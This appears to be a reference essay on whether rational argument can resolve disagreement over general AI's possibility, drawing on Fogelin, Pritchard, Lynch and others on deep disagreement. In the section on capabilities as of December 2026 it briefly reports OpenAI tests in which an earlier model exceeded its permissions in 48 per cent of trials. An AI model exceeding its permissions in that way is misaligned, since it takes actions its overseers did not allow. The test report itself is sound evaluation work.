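# Can rational argument resolve disagreement over whether general AI is possible?

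## What is being disputed, and by whom

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an artificial system with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. A chess program can only play chess, while a person can also work out why an opponent has left the room angry and later put the scene into a novel. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain what the word "general" adds. The mathematician Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether machines could think, and people have argued ever since over whether anyone could build such a machine, with few changing sides.

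In autumn 2026 two opposed answers appeared within five weeks of each other. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the release of GPT-6 Astra, a new model from OpenAI. Daniel Sims, in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, counted this as Huang's second such announcement of the year. On 9 October Jobst Landgrebe and the University at Buffalo philosopher Barry Smith, in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), repeated the claim of their 2022 book that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence.

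Huang and the two scholars may mean different things by "AGI". They may also disagree about facts, or about whether a certain proof works. Or they may have what philosophers call a deep disagreement, which comes from conflicts between the assumptions people reason from, rather than from error, bias or missing facts. To find out, one has to know exactly what each party claims, and the phrase "general AI is impossible" does little to clarify this.

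### Four issues under one word

People who argue about general AI tend to conflate whether it is possible in principle, whether it is achievable in practice, whether it already exists, and whether it would be dangerous. General AI is possible in principle if logic, mathematics and the laws of nature do not rule it out. It is achievable in practice if people could actually learn, model and build enough to produce it. Whatever exists is achievable, and whatever is achievable is possible in principle, but the reverse does not hold in either case. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point by writing that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

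Van Rooij and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, quote Fodor because their own position depends on the gap between what is possible in principle and what is feasible. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle do it. But they argue that producing a human-like system by machine learning from human behaviour is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method can solve the problem in general without the work growing out of all proportion as the problem gets larger. They call this "possible in principle but provably infeasible".

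Landgrebe and Smith are harder to classify. When their book came out, Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) that general AI lies "beyond the boundary of what is even in principle achievable" by a machine. In the 2026 paper, he and Landgrebe write that their view is compatible with simulating a brain in principle, but they deny that anyone could ever obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions needed to do it. They call themselves strict materialists and do not appeal to a soul or any non-physical mental substance. William Rapaport, replying to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they establish only a practical impossibility, and only for the mathematical techniques now in use. Landgrebe and Smith reject that last restriction because they doubt that the human mind could ever create the mathematics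 required.

"Impossible" has at least five senses in this literature. Something may be impossible because the idea contains a contradiction, as with a largest prime number, or because it would break a law of nature, as with a perpetual motion machine. It may also be impossible because no mathematics that humans could devise would capture it, because every method would take too long, or merely because present techniques fall short. An argument that establishes one kind of impossibility may not establish another, so readers should ask which is meant when a text doesn't specify.

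Anyone who thinks general AI exists must also think it achievable, and anyone who thinks it achievable must think it possible, but otherwise a person can combine answers to the four issues fairly freely. A possibility sceptic denies that general AI is possible in principle or achievable in practice. A risk sceptic thinks catastrophe from AI very unlikely, whatever they think about general AI. Landgrebe and Smith are both. They deny that general AI can exist, and they dismiss as hyperbole the fear that hyperintelligent systems will "switch off" mankind. Van Rooij and colleagues are also possibility sceptics, at least about the machine-learning route and the next few decades, but they see harm in mistaking today's systems for minds, because people who do so end up with an impoverished picture of their own minds.

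People who think general AI is achievable but has not yet arrived disagree about what it would bring. Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, said in January 2025 that it was coming "very, very soon" and would help to open a golden age. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky fears that people will build a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, before they know how to control it. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) criticizes both views. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender regard "AGI" as too vague to name any particular technology, and they treat stories of machines saving or ruining humanity as fringe beliefs with powerful supporters. They still think the pursuit of general AI does real damage now, because it draws money and political attention away from ordinary social problems.

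Others say that general AI already exists. Huang is one, and he welcomes it. Four academics at the University of California San Diego, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), make a more careful case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. Their standard is the individual human, who is neither perfect nor expert in every subject. They argue that current language models meet that standard and that humans are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). According to Johnson, who wrote up the work for their university, they call the moment "remarkable and concerning" and treat shared governance of AI as urgent.

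Whether an AI system feels anything is a separate question that easily enters the argument without being identified as such. A system could conceivably solve every problem a person can solve and feel nothing. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) presents two opposing views. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects many researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says that they "do not feel, experience, or suffer". Suleyman's denial leaves open how capable the systems are or may become.

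### The objectors

Possibility sceptics have very different reasons for their view, so an answer to one group often does not address another. Some, such as Landgrebe and Smith or van Rooij and colleagues, argue from mathematics that a formal obstacle prevents any feasible program from reaching human intelligence. Others, most famously the philosopher John Searle, argue that thinking depends on the biology of brains, so a program running on silicon could at best imitate it. Some religious thinkers hold that thought belongs to a soul, which only God can give. Turing answered a version of this argument in 1950.

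A last group argues that AI has a history of broken promises and that its test results prove less than they seem to. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis, Stevan Harnad and Ben Goertzel among scholars who deny that success on narrow tests shows general intelligence. But doubting that present systems have general intelligence is not, by itself, a reason to doubt that later ones could. Goertzel, for example, has spent much of his career trying to build general AI.

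The groups overlap. Landgrebe and Smith spend half of their paper on flaws in the tests, though they say these flaws only weaken the opposing case and do not prove their own mathematical thesis.

### Credence, evidence and equally informed opponents

Most opinions about whether general AI is possible are less definite than yes or no. Philosophers describe them with credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that general AI is achievable and someone with a credence of 0.6 both lean towards yes, but they disagree about how likely it is, and they may reasonably want different laws.

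Evidence changes credences, and how far it should do so depends on the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a new system does something that is four times as probable if general AI is achievable within twenty years as if it is not. An undecided person, with a credence of 0.5 that it is achievable, has odds of 1 to 1, which become 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8. A doubter at 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99, which become 4 to 99, a credence of about 0.04. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly and become more confident, but the gap between their credences has grown from 0.49 to 0.76. A single impressive demonstration can therefore leave careful people further apart, though a run of further results of the same strength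 would eventually bring them together.

They may also disagree about the ratio itself. If a test's questions have leaked into a system's training data, a high score is nearly as probable for a system without general ability as for one with it. The ratio is then close to 1, and the score should change people's views very little. Landgrebe and Smith think something like this has happened with several prominent tests.

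Other people's opinions are also evidence. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question when they are about equally likely to answer it correctly, given their ability, information, time, biases and so on. *Disagreement* (2018), Bryan Frances and Jonathan Matheson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two students, Janice and Danny, who often reach different answers to the same mathematics problem. When they differed in the past, each was right 40 per cent of the time, and both were wrong the other 20 per cent. If Danny learns that Janice has a different answer to today's problem, his credence in his own should drop to about 0.4, on the track record alone.

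Frances and Matheson give a second case. Someone is very sure that the climate is warming and thinks Taylor is as likely as they are to judge the matter correctly, so they expect Taylor to agree. If Taylor disagreed, they would be 95 per cent confident that the mistake was Taylor's. They regard Taylor as a peer until the disagreement, which they then take as a sign that something has gone wrong with Taylor's judgement.

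The dispute over general AI looks more like the climate case than the homework case. Smith and Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author of the *Nature* comment, are both professional philosophers who have written on the question, and an outsider would struggle to rank them. But Smith is sure enough of his conclusion that he could treat Chen's as a sign of error, and Chen could do the same to him. Janice and Danny can check themselves against years of marked homework. There is no similar record of answers about general AI, so track records can't settle which philosopher should give way. Philosophers are also divided over whether peers who disagree should both lower their confidence, as conciliatory views hold, or may stand firm, as steadfast views allow.

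### What AI systems can do as of December 2026

The strongest AI systems now write software, operate computers through ordinary screens, browse the web and help to solve open problems in mathematics. Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026) gives the figures that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September, and newer models have followed since. The model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. In OpenAI's own run of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules the player has to discover, it scored 99.9 per cent. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks on an ordinary computer, it succeeded 72.6 per cent of the time and took about 40 minutes per task. Sims notes in TechSpot that GPT-6 Astra trails Claude, Anthropic's rival model family, in some areas. OpenAI also tested whether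 models exceed their permissions when they face a difficult or impossible task. Its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the trials.

These results have not changed minds at either end of the dispute. Chen and colleagues had already declared in February, seven months before GPT-6 Astra came out, that general AI existed. Landgrebe and Smith published five weeks after the model's release and reached the same conclusion as before.

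### Decisions that will not wait

Governments and companies are acting on one answer or another. Hanna and Bender trace two large decisions of 2025 partly to promises of general AI. One is Stargate, the AI infrastructure investment programme that President Trump announced alongside Son and the heads of OpenAI and Oracle. The other is a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed and the Senate later struck out. In his message of September 2026, Huang mentioned 400,000 more Nvidia processors that were about to come into service. Landgrebe and Smith's position implies that much of this money is being spent on something that cannot exist, while Yudkowsky's implies that it is funding a catastrophe.

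A person who cannot tell who is right may suspend judgement, and often should, but a government cannot avoid choosing how to act. Frances and Matheson describe a doctor who finds the arguments for surgery and for medication evenly balanced. She can decline to believe that either is better, but her patient goes without surgery while she deliberates. Likewise, a legislature that waits for the experts on general AI to agree is choosing to leave things as they are while it waits.

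Whether argument can resolve the dispute affects how lawmakers can respond to it. If the parties differ mainly over proofs or facts, lawmakers can fund the missing work and revise the law when the results come in. Waiting gains nothing if the parties differ over assumptions that no result would change, and the practical task is then to write rules that both sides could accept while still thinking each other mistaken.

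## What makes a disagreement deep

The philosophical study of deep disagreement began with Robert Fogelin's paper *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985). Fogelin argued that two people must already share a great deal, most of which they never mention, before either can give the other a reason.

### Normal argument

Fogelin imagines two people out on errands. The driver says he is taking a certain road because he wants to pick up the fish last. His passenger wants to go to the supermarket last, so that the ice cream doesn't melt. The driver objects that the traffic that way is horrible at this hour, and she points out that it is Saturday. The argument may become heated, but either of them could win it, because they know the same streets and both want the fish fresh and the ice cream frozen.

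An argument is normal, in Fogelin's sense, when the parties share many background beliefs and preferences and agree on how to settle what they dispute. If two baseball fans disagree about whether Rod Carew hit more triples last year than George Brett, they can look it up in the record book. Someone might be able to prove that the book is wrong. But a fan who asks why anyone should trust record books at all is no longer arguing about triples, and Fogelin would dismiss the challenge rather than try to answer it.

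Lavorerio (2019), in *Fogelin's Theory of Deep Disagreements*, connects this with Fogelin's later work on knowledge. Consulting a record book justifies a belief only for people who take for granted, for instance, that such books are not systematically deceptive. Lavorerio contrasts this with a friend who urges her to see a doctor because of the position of Mars. If the friend had mentioned a mole that had changed colour, Lavorerio could have weighed the point, even if it left her unconvinced. But she doesn't accept that the planets affect people's lives, so she doesn't regard the remark about Mars as an argument at all, even a bad one.

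Criticism also needs common ground. To call someone pig-headed is to accuse them of resisting reasons they would accept if they had less at stake, which makes no sense if they never accepted reasons of that sort.

### Fogelin's definition

Fogelin says a deep disagreement arises from "a clash of framework propositions", the underlying principles that people's arguments rely on. When baseball fans argue, for example, they assume that record books are reliable. People in a deep disagreement may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous. Fogelin mentions two signs of such a disagreement: it persists after both sides have answered the normal criticisms, such as that an argument is slanted or begs the question, and appeals to facts do not settle it.

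Fogelin's main example is abortion. Opponents can agree on when the heartbeat begins, when brain waves first appear and when the fetus could survive outside the womb. They can even agree that human life is sacred. They still disagree about abortion because they differ over whether the fetus has the moral status of a person. Fogelin thought that bringing this hidden premise into the open would not help. One side would say that the fetus is a person because an immortal soul enters the egg at conception or very soon after, and their reasons for believing this would come from a tradition that rests on revelation and faith. The dispute therefore comes from "a whole system of mutually supporting propositions", together with models and ways of acting, rather than from a single premise. Fogelin concluded that argument cannot resolve such a clash, though some philosophers dispute this.

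His other example is quotas for minorities in hiring and admissions. Opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that one social group can have a claim against another. The two sides could agree on all the history and statistics without coming any closer to agreeing about quotas.

Fogelin did not think that deep disagreements are common, or that they prevent people from discussing other subjects. A man who thinks it impious to conserve natural resources because the second coming is near may still be an expert on short-term leases, and one can argue with him about leases in the normal way.

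Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, finds two models of depth in Fogelin's paper. In the "logical" model, people disagree over particular beliefs that nobody could support or refute with sound reasons. In the "dialectical" model, they disagree over whole systems of belief. Every belief is then open to discussion, but the reasons one side offers are unacceptable within the other side's system. Arroyo illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Cardinal Bellarmine regarded Copernicus's astronomy as a useful device for navigation and similar calculations, while Galileo thought it described the heavens as they are. Their dispute rested on differences over what science should accept as evidence and how to square observation with scripture. Dialectical depth comes in degrees, since two systems may share many beliefs or few, whereas on the logical model a disagreement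 is either deep or not.

### Hinges and epistemic principles

Fogelin drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose last notebooks appeared after his death as *On Certainty*. Wittgenstein compared some certainties to the hinges of a door, because they must stay fixed for people to question or doubt other things. Most of his examples are mundane, such as people's certainty that they have hands, know their own names and have not visited the moon.

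Duncan Pritchard built a theory of deep disagreement on this idea. In *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement* (2021), he ascribes four properties to hinge commitments. People are as certain of them as they can be of anything. They do not choose them, as a scientist chooses a working hypothesis. They seldom put them into words, but show them in how they act. Reasons do not directly change them. A philosopher who realises that she cannot prove she has hands goes on using them as before. The same proposition can be a hinge at one time and an ordinary belief at another. Someone who wakes in hospital after a serious car crash may well check whether she still has both hands, and what she sees counts as evidence.

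Pritchard holds that a disagreement is deep when people's hinge commitments conflict, as they might between someone from a community where God's existence is an obvious fact of life and someone who grew up in largely secular surroundings. He thinks most differences between people's hinges are superficial, though. A Chinese speaker and an English speaker are certain of different propositions about their native language, but both certainties express what Pritchard calls the über hinge commitment, the underlying commitment that one is not fundamentally wrong about everything. Religious and political hinges can differ more seriously, but he argues that people who understand each other at all must still share many hinges.

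Michael Lynch instead traces the clash to epistemic principles, which are rules about which sources or methods yield justified belief. Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, quotes the definition that Lynch gave in 2010. A disagreement is deep, on that definition, when it meets four conditions:

1. Commonality: the parties share one or more epistemic goals.
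2. Competition: if the parties affirm different principles for a domain, (a) those principles single out different methods as the most reliable there, and (b) the methods are capable of producing incompatible beliefs about it.
3. Non-arbitration: no further epistemic principle that both parties accept would settle the disagreement.
4. Mutual circularity: the only way to justify the principle or principles at issue is by an epistemically circular argument, one that already relies on the principle it supports.

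A stock case illustrates these conditions. *What is Deep Disagreement?* (Ranalli, 2018) describes two neighbours, Henry and Richard. Henry reads the Bible literally and believes that the Earth is no more than 6,000 years old. Richard, an atheist who relies on geology and evolutionary biology, thinks it is far older. Both want to know the Earth's true age, so they meet the condition of commonality. Their principles compete because Henry regards scripture as the best guide to that age, Richard regards observation and inference as the best, and the two methods give different answers. Non-arbitration holds if they share no further principle that would rank scripture against geology. As for circularity, Henry may end up defending the Bible by citing it, while Richard would have to use observation and inference to show that they work.

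Even this case is not a purely deep disagreement, because Henry also believes that scientists have misled the public about the age of the Earth. Someone could investigate the conspiracy claims he offers as evidence.

Ranalli (2020), in *Rationally Maintaining a Worldview*, calls Lynch's definition too restrictive because it does not fit disagreement over abortion well, since the two sides need not differ over methods of finding things out. Ranalli wants to add fundamental normative principles, which concern what people ought to do or value. According to Melchior's *Rationally irresolvable disagreement* (2023), Thirza Lagewaard objects that the standard examples involve only derived principles, not fundamental ones. Non-arbitration also comes close to making deep disagreements irresolvable by definition, and Ranalli thinks philosophers should have to argue for that conclusion. It seems better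 to define depth by where a disagreement comes from, and then ask separately whether reasons could end it.

Hinges and basic epistemic principles are similar enough to share one term, "framework commitment", which means an assumption that a person's reasoning depends on and that the person does not normally test. Ranalli and Lagewaard's *Deep Disagreement (Part 1)* (2022) also describes a hybrid of the hinge and epistemic-principle theories.

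### Disagreements that only look deep

The heat of a disagreement is a poor guide to its depth. The driver and his passenger may shout at each other about the fish, but they can still settle the matter by checking the calendar. Two theologians of different faiths might calmly discuss their deep disagreement about the nature of God. Almagro (2024), in *Deep disagreement and deep conflict*, treats disagreement and conflict as two different ways a dispute can be deep, and argues that deep disagreements are not in general less fruitful than other kinds.

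A disagreement can last without being deep. A football fan may insist for thirty years that a goal was offside, although he has seen the replay and knows the rule. Fogelin would call him pig-headed, and an impartial spectator could establish that he is. Deep disagreements tend to last, but this alone does not make them impossible to resolve.

Epistemic peers can disagree about trivial things. In one of Ranalli's cases, Johnny thinks a restaurant bill comes to $20 and Maria thinks it comes to $22. When they check the bill again, Johnny sees the figure he had missed. He and Maria trust the same arithmetic and the same piece of paper, but Henry and Richard have no such shared basis for settling their disagreement. Parties to a deep disagreement may also find it hard to regard each other as peers. Lavorerio (2023), in *Cognitive Peerhood, Epistemic Disdain, and Affective Polarisation*, asks whether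 people who disagree deeply can avoid thinking each other unreasonable.

Two people arguing about which of two cities is bigger may find that one means population and the other means area. Their dispute is then verbal, and once they notice this, they have nothing left to argue about. Arroyo (2024) points out that even people with very different systems of belief must agree on what the disputed words mean, or they are not really disagreeing.

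Deep disagreement does not imply that both sides are right, even when both have reasoned carefully from their starting points. The Earth has only one age, so at least one of Henry and Richard is wrong about it. The usual candidates for faultless disagreement, in which neither party has made a mistake, are disagreements about taste. If one person finds liquorice delicious and another finds it disgusting, arguably neither is mistaken.

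### Should philosophers drop the term?

Philosophers normally test a definition against cases that competent speakers recognise. In 1963 Edmund Gettier undermined the definition of knowledge as justified true belief by describing people who have a justified true belief and yet, intuitively, do not know. Guido Melchior argues that nobody can test definitions of deep disagreement this way, because Fogelin introduced the term himself and speakers have no common intuitions about it. Fogelin's examples were abortion and quotas, whereas more recent writers prefer disputes with creationists and conspiracy theorists, and Melchior sees no way to decide whose examples are right. "Deep" is also ambiguous, since it can describe a dispute that is hard to end or one about a profound question.

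Melchior doubts that Fogelin's own examples fit Fogelin's definition, because opponents on abortion can plausibly appeal to more fundamental moral principles that they share. He objects to the umbrella term "deep disagreement" and proposes studying disagreements about hinges, disagreements about epistemic principles and rationally irresolvable disagreements, each under its own name. A disagreement is objectively irresolvable if no rule of rationality exists by which the parties could settle it. It is subjectively irresolvable if the parties follow their own beliefs about evidence and rationality, and those beliefs overlap too little for them to agree.

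Arroyo (2025), in *Folk and Theoretical Concepts of Deep Disagreements*, rejects his starting point. Arroyo found more than 8,000 uses of "deep disagreement" in *The Washington Post*, more than 1,400 in the academic database JSTOR, and over 6,500 in Google Books from the years before Fogelin's paper. Arroyo argues that the disagreements people call deep typically involve large groups and important matters, and that they are heated, persistent, polarised, concerned with fundamental questions and tied to many other issues. No single trait is necessary, but the more of them a dispute has, the more natural it is to call it deep.

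Arroyo thinks philosophers are trying to explain what lies behind the everyday notion of deep disagreement. He compares them to doctors, who found that hearing loss has several causes and named each one. The hinge theory may explain some of the disagreements that people call deep, and the epistemic-principle theory may explain others. No theory of this type will explain a dispute that comes merely from bias or incompetence, as many people suspect the dispute between flat-earthers and astronomers does.

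The word counts are weaker evidence than they look. Newspapers also write about deep regret, but that doesn't show that the public has a special concept of it. Arroyo's case depends on his list of typical traits, which comes from his own reading of the texts. But he and Melchior agree that disagreements that look alike can have quite different sources, and this matters more here than whether they should share a name. The options for future work in *What deep disagreements are and are not* (2025) include adopting a pluralist view, repairing an existing account and abandoning the term.

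The dispute over general AI has most of the traits on Arroyo's list. It has lasted more than seventy years, it is often heated, and it bears on how people see themselves. An observer cannot tell from these traits whether the parties disagree about words, proofs, facts or framework commitments.

### The four questions

The following test is this reference's own tool. It draws on the work above, but none of these philosophers proposed it in this form.

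1. Does the dispute vanish when the parties fix their terms? If so, it was verbal.
2. Do both sides accept one standard of proof? If they do, and the claim is one that a proof could settle, the dispute is formal.
3. Can each side name in advance an observation that would count against its view? If so, the dispute is empirical.
4. Do the sides differ over what counts as a reason? If so, it is a framework disagreement.

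People have to name the observation in advance because almost anyone can explain away an unwelcome result after seeing it. The observation is useful only if it is much more likely on one view than on the other. Failing to name one does not prove that a dispute is deep. Landgrebe and Smith, for instance, rest much of their case against general AI on mathematics, and nobody can name an observation that would refute a theorem. Other people cannot name one because they have never thought about it or because they are stubborn.

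In *Deep Disagreement, Epistemic Norms, and Epistemic Self-trust*, Barker (2023) defines deep disagreement as disagreement caused by fundamental differences in what people treat as reasons for belief, which is close to the fourth question. That question comes last because deciding that an opponent reasons within another framework is a tempting way to avoid answering their arguments. Fogelin saw this danger and asked why, if reasons run out in the end, we shouldn't use mere persuasion from the start. He half-jokingly wondered whether logicians should keep deep disagreements secret, as the Pythagoreans supposedly did with the irrationality of the square root of two.

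In an invented exchange, Ines, a software engineer, tells her neighbour Walter, a retired logic teacher, that general AI has arrived. The assistant she uses at work writes programs, drafts contracts and has taught her some Portuguese. Walter replies that general AI is impossible because a machine follows a finite list of rules, and no finite list can cover the endless variety of situations a person may face.

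Ines and Walter first define their terms. Ines uses "general AI" to mean a system that does most desk work as well as an ordinary adult, while Walter uses it to mean one that could take on anything a person can, including physical work in unfamiliar places. They then agree that the assistant meets her standard but not his. This settles their dispute over whether general AI has arrived, which was only about what the term meant. They still disagree about whether any machine could ever meet Walter's standard.

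Walter claims that his argument about rules proves no program could be generally intelligent. He and Ines accept the same logic, so when she points out that a program of a few lines can add any two whole numbers, he sees that a finite list of rules can cover endlessly many cases and that his inference fails. He then adds a new premise, that life varies in ways that sums do not. This may well be true, but it is a claim about the world and about what programs can learn to handle, so the formal dispute has become an empirical one.

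Ines therefore asks him for a prediction. Walter says that no machine will ever run a small dairy farm on its own for a year, and that he would reconsider if one did. Ines says she would lose confidence if, in twenty years, farmers were eager to buy such a machine and nobody had managed to build one. Each has named an observation that would count against their own view, though they may have to wait a long time for it.

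Walter adds that a machine that ran the farm faultlessly would still understand nothing. He says he knows from his own case what understanding is, and that no amount of behaviour could reveal it in a machine. Ines answers that behaviour is the only evidence anyone has of understanding in others. She accuses him of inconsistency, since he relies on what his granddaughter says and does to judge that she understands him. Walter replies that his granddaughter is a living human being like himself, so he can reason from his own case to hers. Ines doesn't see why the likeness should matter. Walter has answered a normal criticism, and nothing that happens on the farm would settle the dispute. They differ over what counts as a reason for ascribing understanding. Both of Fogelin's signs are present, although further conversation might uncover an ordinary mistake on one side.

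So one dispute can be of several kinds at once, and the parts affect one another. If general AI requires only the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence, Walter could lose his bet on the farm, admit that general AI exists, and still deny that it understands anything. If he insists that nothing is intelligent unless it understands, his framework disagreement with Ines extends to the whole question, and the outcome of the bet no longer bears on whether general AI is possible.

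## Whether reasons can settle a deep disagreement

Walter and Ines ran out of reasons they both accepted when they reached the question of whether behaviour can show understanding. Fogelin thought that people in this position could keep talking but could not settle the question by argument. Much of the later work on deep disagreement responds to his view.

### Fogelin's argument

Fogelin did not number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

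1. People can resolve a disagreement by arguing only if they share a background of beliefs, preferences and ways of settling disputes.
2. People in a deep disagreement lack the part of that background that bears on their dispute.
3. So they cannot resolve it by arguing.
4. Arguing is the only rational way to resolve a disagreement.
5. So nobody can resolve a deep disagreement rationally.

Turner and Wright, in *Revisiting Deep Disagreement*, distinguish the claim that argument cannot resolve deep disagreements from the stronger claim that no rational procedure can. They think Fogelin and his defenders conflate the two. Fogelin wrote that in a deep disagreement the language of argument "becomes pointless", and when he asked which rational procedures could resolve one, he answered "NONE". He needs a further premise to get from the weaker claim to the stronger, and he does not defend it.

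Turner and Wright support the first premise with an example in which some students find their professor's office open and empty. One thinks the professor has gone for the day. Another points to a steaming cup of coffee on the desk and says he has just seen her in class, so they all conclude that she will soon be back. They take for granted that coffee cools quickly, that cups do not appear on desks by themselves, that the classroom is nearby, and much else. Someone who lacked much of this knowledge would need an education before the remark about the coffee could mean anything to them.

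Fogelin allowed for degrees, saying that argument becomes impossible "to the extent" that its context becomes less normal. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, takes him to mean that arguing gets harder as common ground shrinks, until in some cases it is impossible in practice, though perhaps not in principle. Even on this reading, the claim matters to anyone deciding whether to spend time arguing with an opponent.

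### Three senses of "resolvable"

Philosophers who call a deep disagreement rationally resolvable may mean that there is a sufficient reason that each side ought to accept. They may mean that both sides would be moved by that reason if they were given it. Or they may mean that the two sides would end up with the same attitude to the question.

People can have sufficient reason to change their minds without doing so. Geological evidence gives Henry, a creationist, sufficient reason to believe that the Earth is billions of years old, but it doesn't persuade him, because he ranks scripture above geology. People can also change their minds without reaching agreement. If a long discussion moves one person's credence from 0.95 to 0.8 and another's from 0.05 to 0.2, both have changed their minds a good deal but still lean opposite ways. And agreement alone does not show that reasons produced it.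 Melchior, in *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, imagines someone who is struck by lightning and from then on agrees with his opponent, which nobody would call resolving their disagreement.

Pessimists and optimists about deep disagreement often address different questions. Fogelin asked mainly whether argument could bring people to agree, while several of his critics respond by showing that a sufficient reason exists.

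### Does arguing require shared beliefs?

Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, denies that people must share beliefs about their topic to argue productively. They need some common vocabulary to communicate at all. Beyond that, she thinks they need certain skills and commitments. They must be willing to examine any belief the other person challenges, respond rationally to evidence, speak sincerely and let each other speak. They must also be able to identify exactly where they disagree.

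Phillips applies this to Fogelin's baseball fans, whom she calls Boris and Doris. Boris distrusts the record book because he has found many errors in other books from the same publisher. Phillips sees no reason why the two cannot argue about how much weight the book deserves. Their argument would stop if Doris refused even to consider that the book might be wrong, but the obstacle would then be her refusal rather than a missing belief. However, this case is milder than the one Fogelin dismissed, in which a fan distrusts record books in general.

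Phillips has a better point about how Fogelin and his defenders chose their examples. They use disputes about errands to illustrate successful argument and disputes about abortion to illustrate failure. A fairer comparison would set abortion beside serious disagreements that people have settled.

Phillips's account runs into trouble with the commitment to respond rationally to evidence. Henry and Richard could each honour it by his own standards, yet each would think the other was breaking it. Henderson notes that in a deep disagreement we cannot assume that both sides mean the same thing by "evidence". Phillips has shown that people with little in common can exchange reasons in good faith and may learn from doing so, but not that the reasons would persuade both of them. She also accepts that her rules become harder to follow as shared beliefs grow scarcer. For example, two doctors with opposed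 views of medical ethics might need hours to trace their differences but have only minutes to treat the patient.

Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, objects to Fogelin's view of shared beliefs as something that opponents fall back on. He regards them instead as "a product of discussion, argument and debate". He says the interesting case is the one in which people share enough to argue but have no agreed means of settling the matter, and he thinks the disputes over abortion and quotas are like this. The parties can bring out hidden strengths in their own view and hidden weaknesses in the other, and each may discover faults in what they believed and merits in what they rejected. Reasons that cannot settle an issue now may therefore still help to resolve it later.

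Lugg thought this was happening with quotas, where the debate seemed to be moving towards a position that both sides could accept for a time. But the dispute continues, and in 2023 a divided US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. This one disappointing example does not refute Lugg, because he never promised agreement. He argued that a stalemate now is a poor reason to expect a permanent one.

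Turner and Wright accept that some disputes go as Lugg describes. Townspeople who disagree about paying for a football stadium or a light rail line often argue their way to a common view. Turner and Wright say the townspeople can do this because they share so much at the start. When people share too little, they have to change the background itself, which is "another sort of thing entirely". The philosopher Christian Campolo makes a similar objection, which Godden and Brenner (2010) quote with approval in *Wittgenstein and the Logic of Deep Disagreement*. Reasoning together draws on shared training and practice, and "as those resources get thinner, reasoning loses traction". Campolo even thinks pressing on can be dangerous, because people who reach a good answer by luck will credit their skill and try again elsewhere.

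His example is a team of building contractors who find a pack of wild dogs on their site. He says they should discuss whom to call, not how to handle the dogs. Phillips replies that choosing to call an expert is itself a result of reasoning. She seems right about this case, but the contractors agree about who the experts are, and people in a deep disagreement often don't.

### Approaching from the side

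Some critics accept that arguing needs common ground but think deep disagreements have it. Pritchard agrees with Fogelin that nobody can argue someone out of a hinge commitment directly. But these commitments change as the beliefs around them change, so he recommends approaching them "side-on", starting from neighbouring beliefs that both parties share and working outwards.

One certainty in Wittgenstein's notes changed in much this way. Around 1950 he treated it as beyond serious doubt that nobody had been to the moon or could get there. Less than twenty years later, two people walked on it. In the meantime the public had learned about rockets, satellites and people in orbit, and could fit each new fact with what they already believed. By the time of the landing, flatly denying that anyone could reach the moon would have sounded odd.

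The example is favourable because nearly everyone trusted the same newspapers and the same physics. Shared neighbouring beliefs are harder to find between Henry and Richard. Henderson adds that common ground is of no use until the parties can identify it, and that people often cannot say what their own deepest commitments are, let alone compare them with someone else's. A side-on approach also favours neither party. Conversations about neighbouring matters might bring Henry closer to Richard, Richard closer to Henry, or both to some third position. Pritchard gives grounds for thinking that reasons can help move people with conflicting hinges over time, but not for expecting those people to converge.

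Lynch looks for common ground in what people want. He thinks that neither party can justify a basic epistemic principle without circularity, so reasons that bear on whether it leads to truth cannot settle their disagreement. They can still give practical reasons for accepting a principle by asking which principles it would be sensible to live by, whether or not anyone can prove them reliable.

To answer this, Lynch borrows a device from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked which rules of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. In Lynch's version, which he calls the epistemic method game, the players choose epistemic principles for a world that they will have to share. They do not know what that world is like, which methods work in it, or which methods they will themselves want to use. A player who backed the revelations of one particular prophet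 would be taking a great risk, because she might turn out to be someone with no access to the prophet and no way of checking what he said. Lynch argues that self-interested players would favour methods with four properties:

- repeatable, so that using the method again in similar circumstances gives similar results;
- adaptable, so that people can apply it to new kinds of problem;
- public, so that others can judge how well it works;
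- widespread, so that most people have the abilities it calls for.

Observation does well on all four counts. Private revelation does badly.

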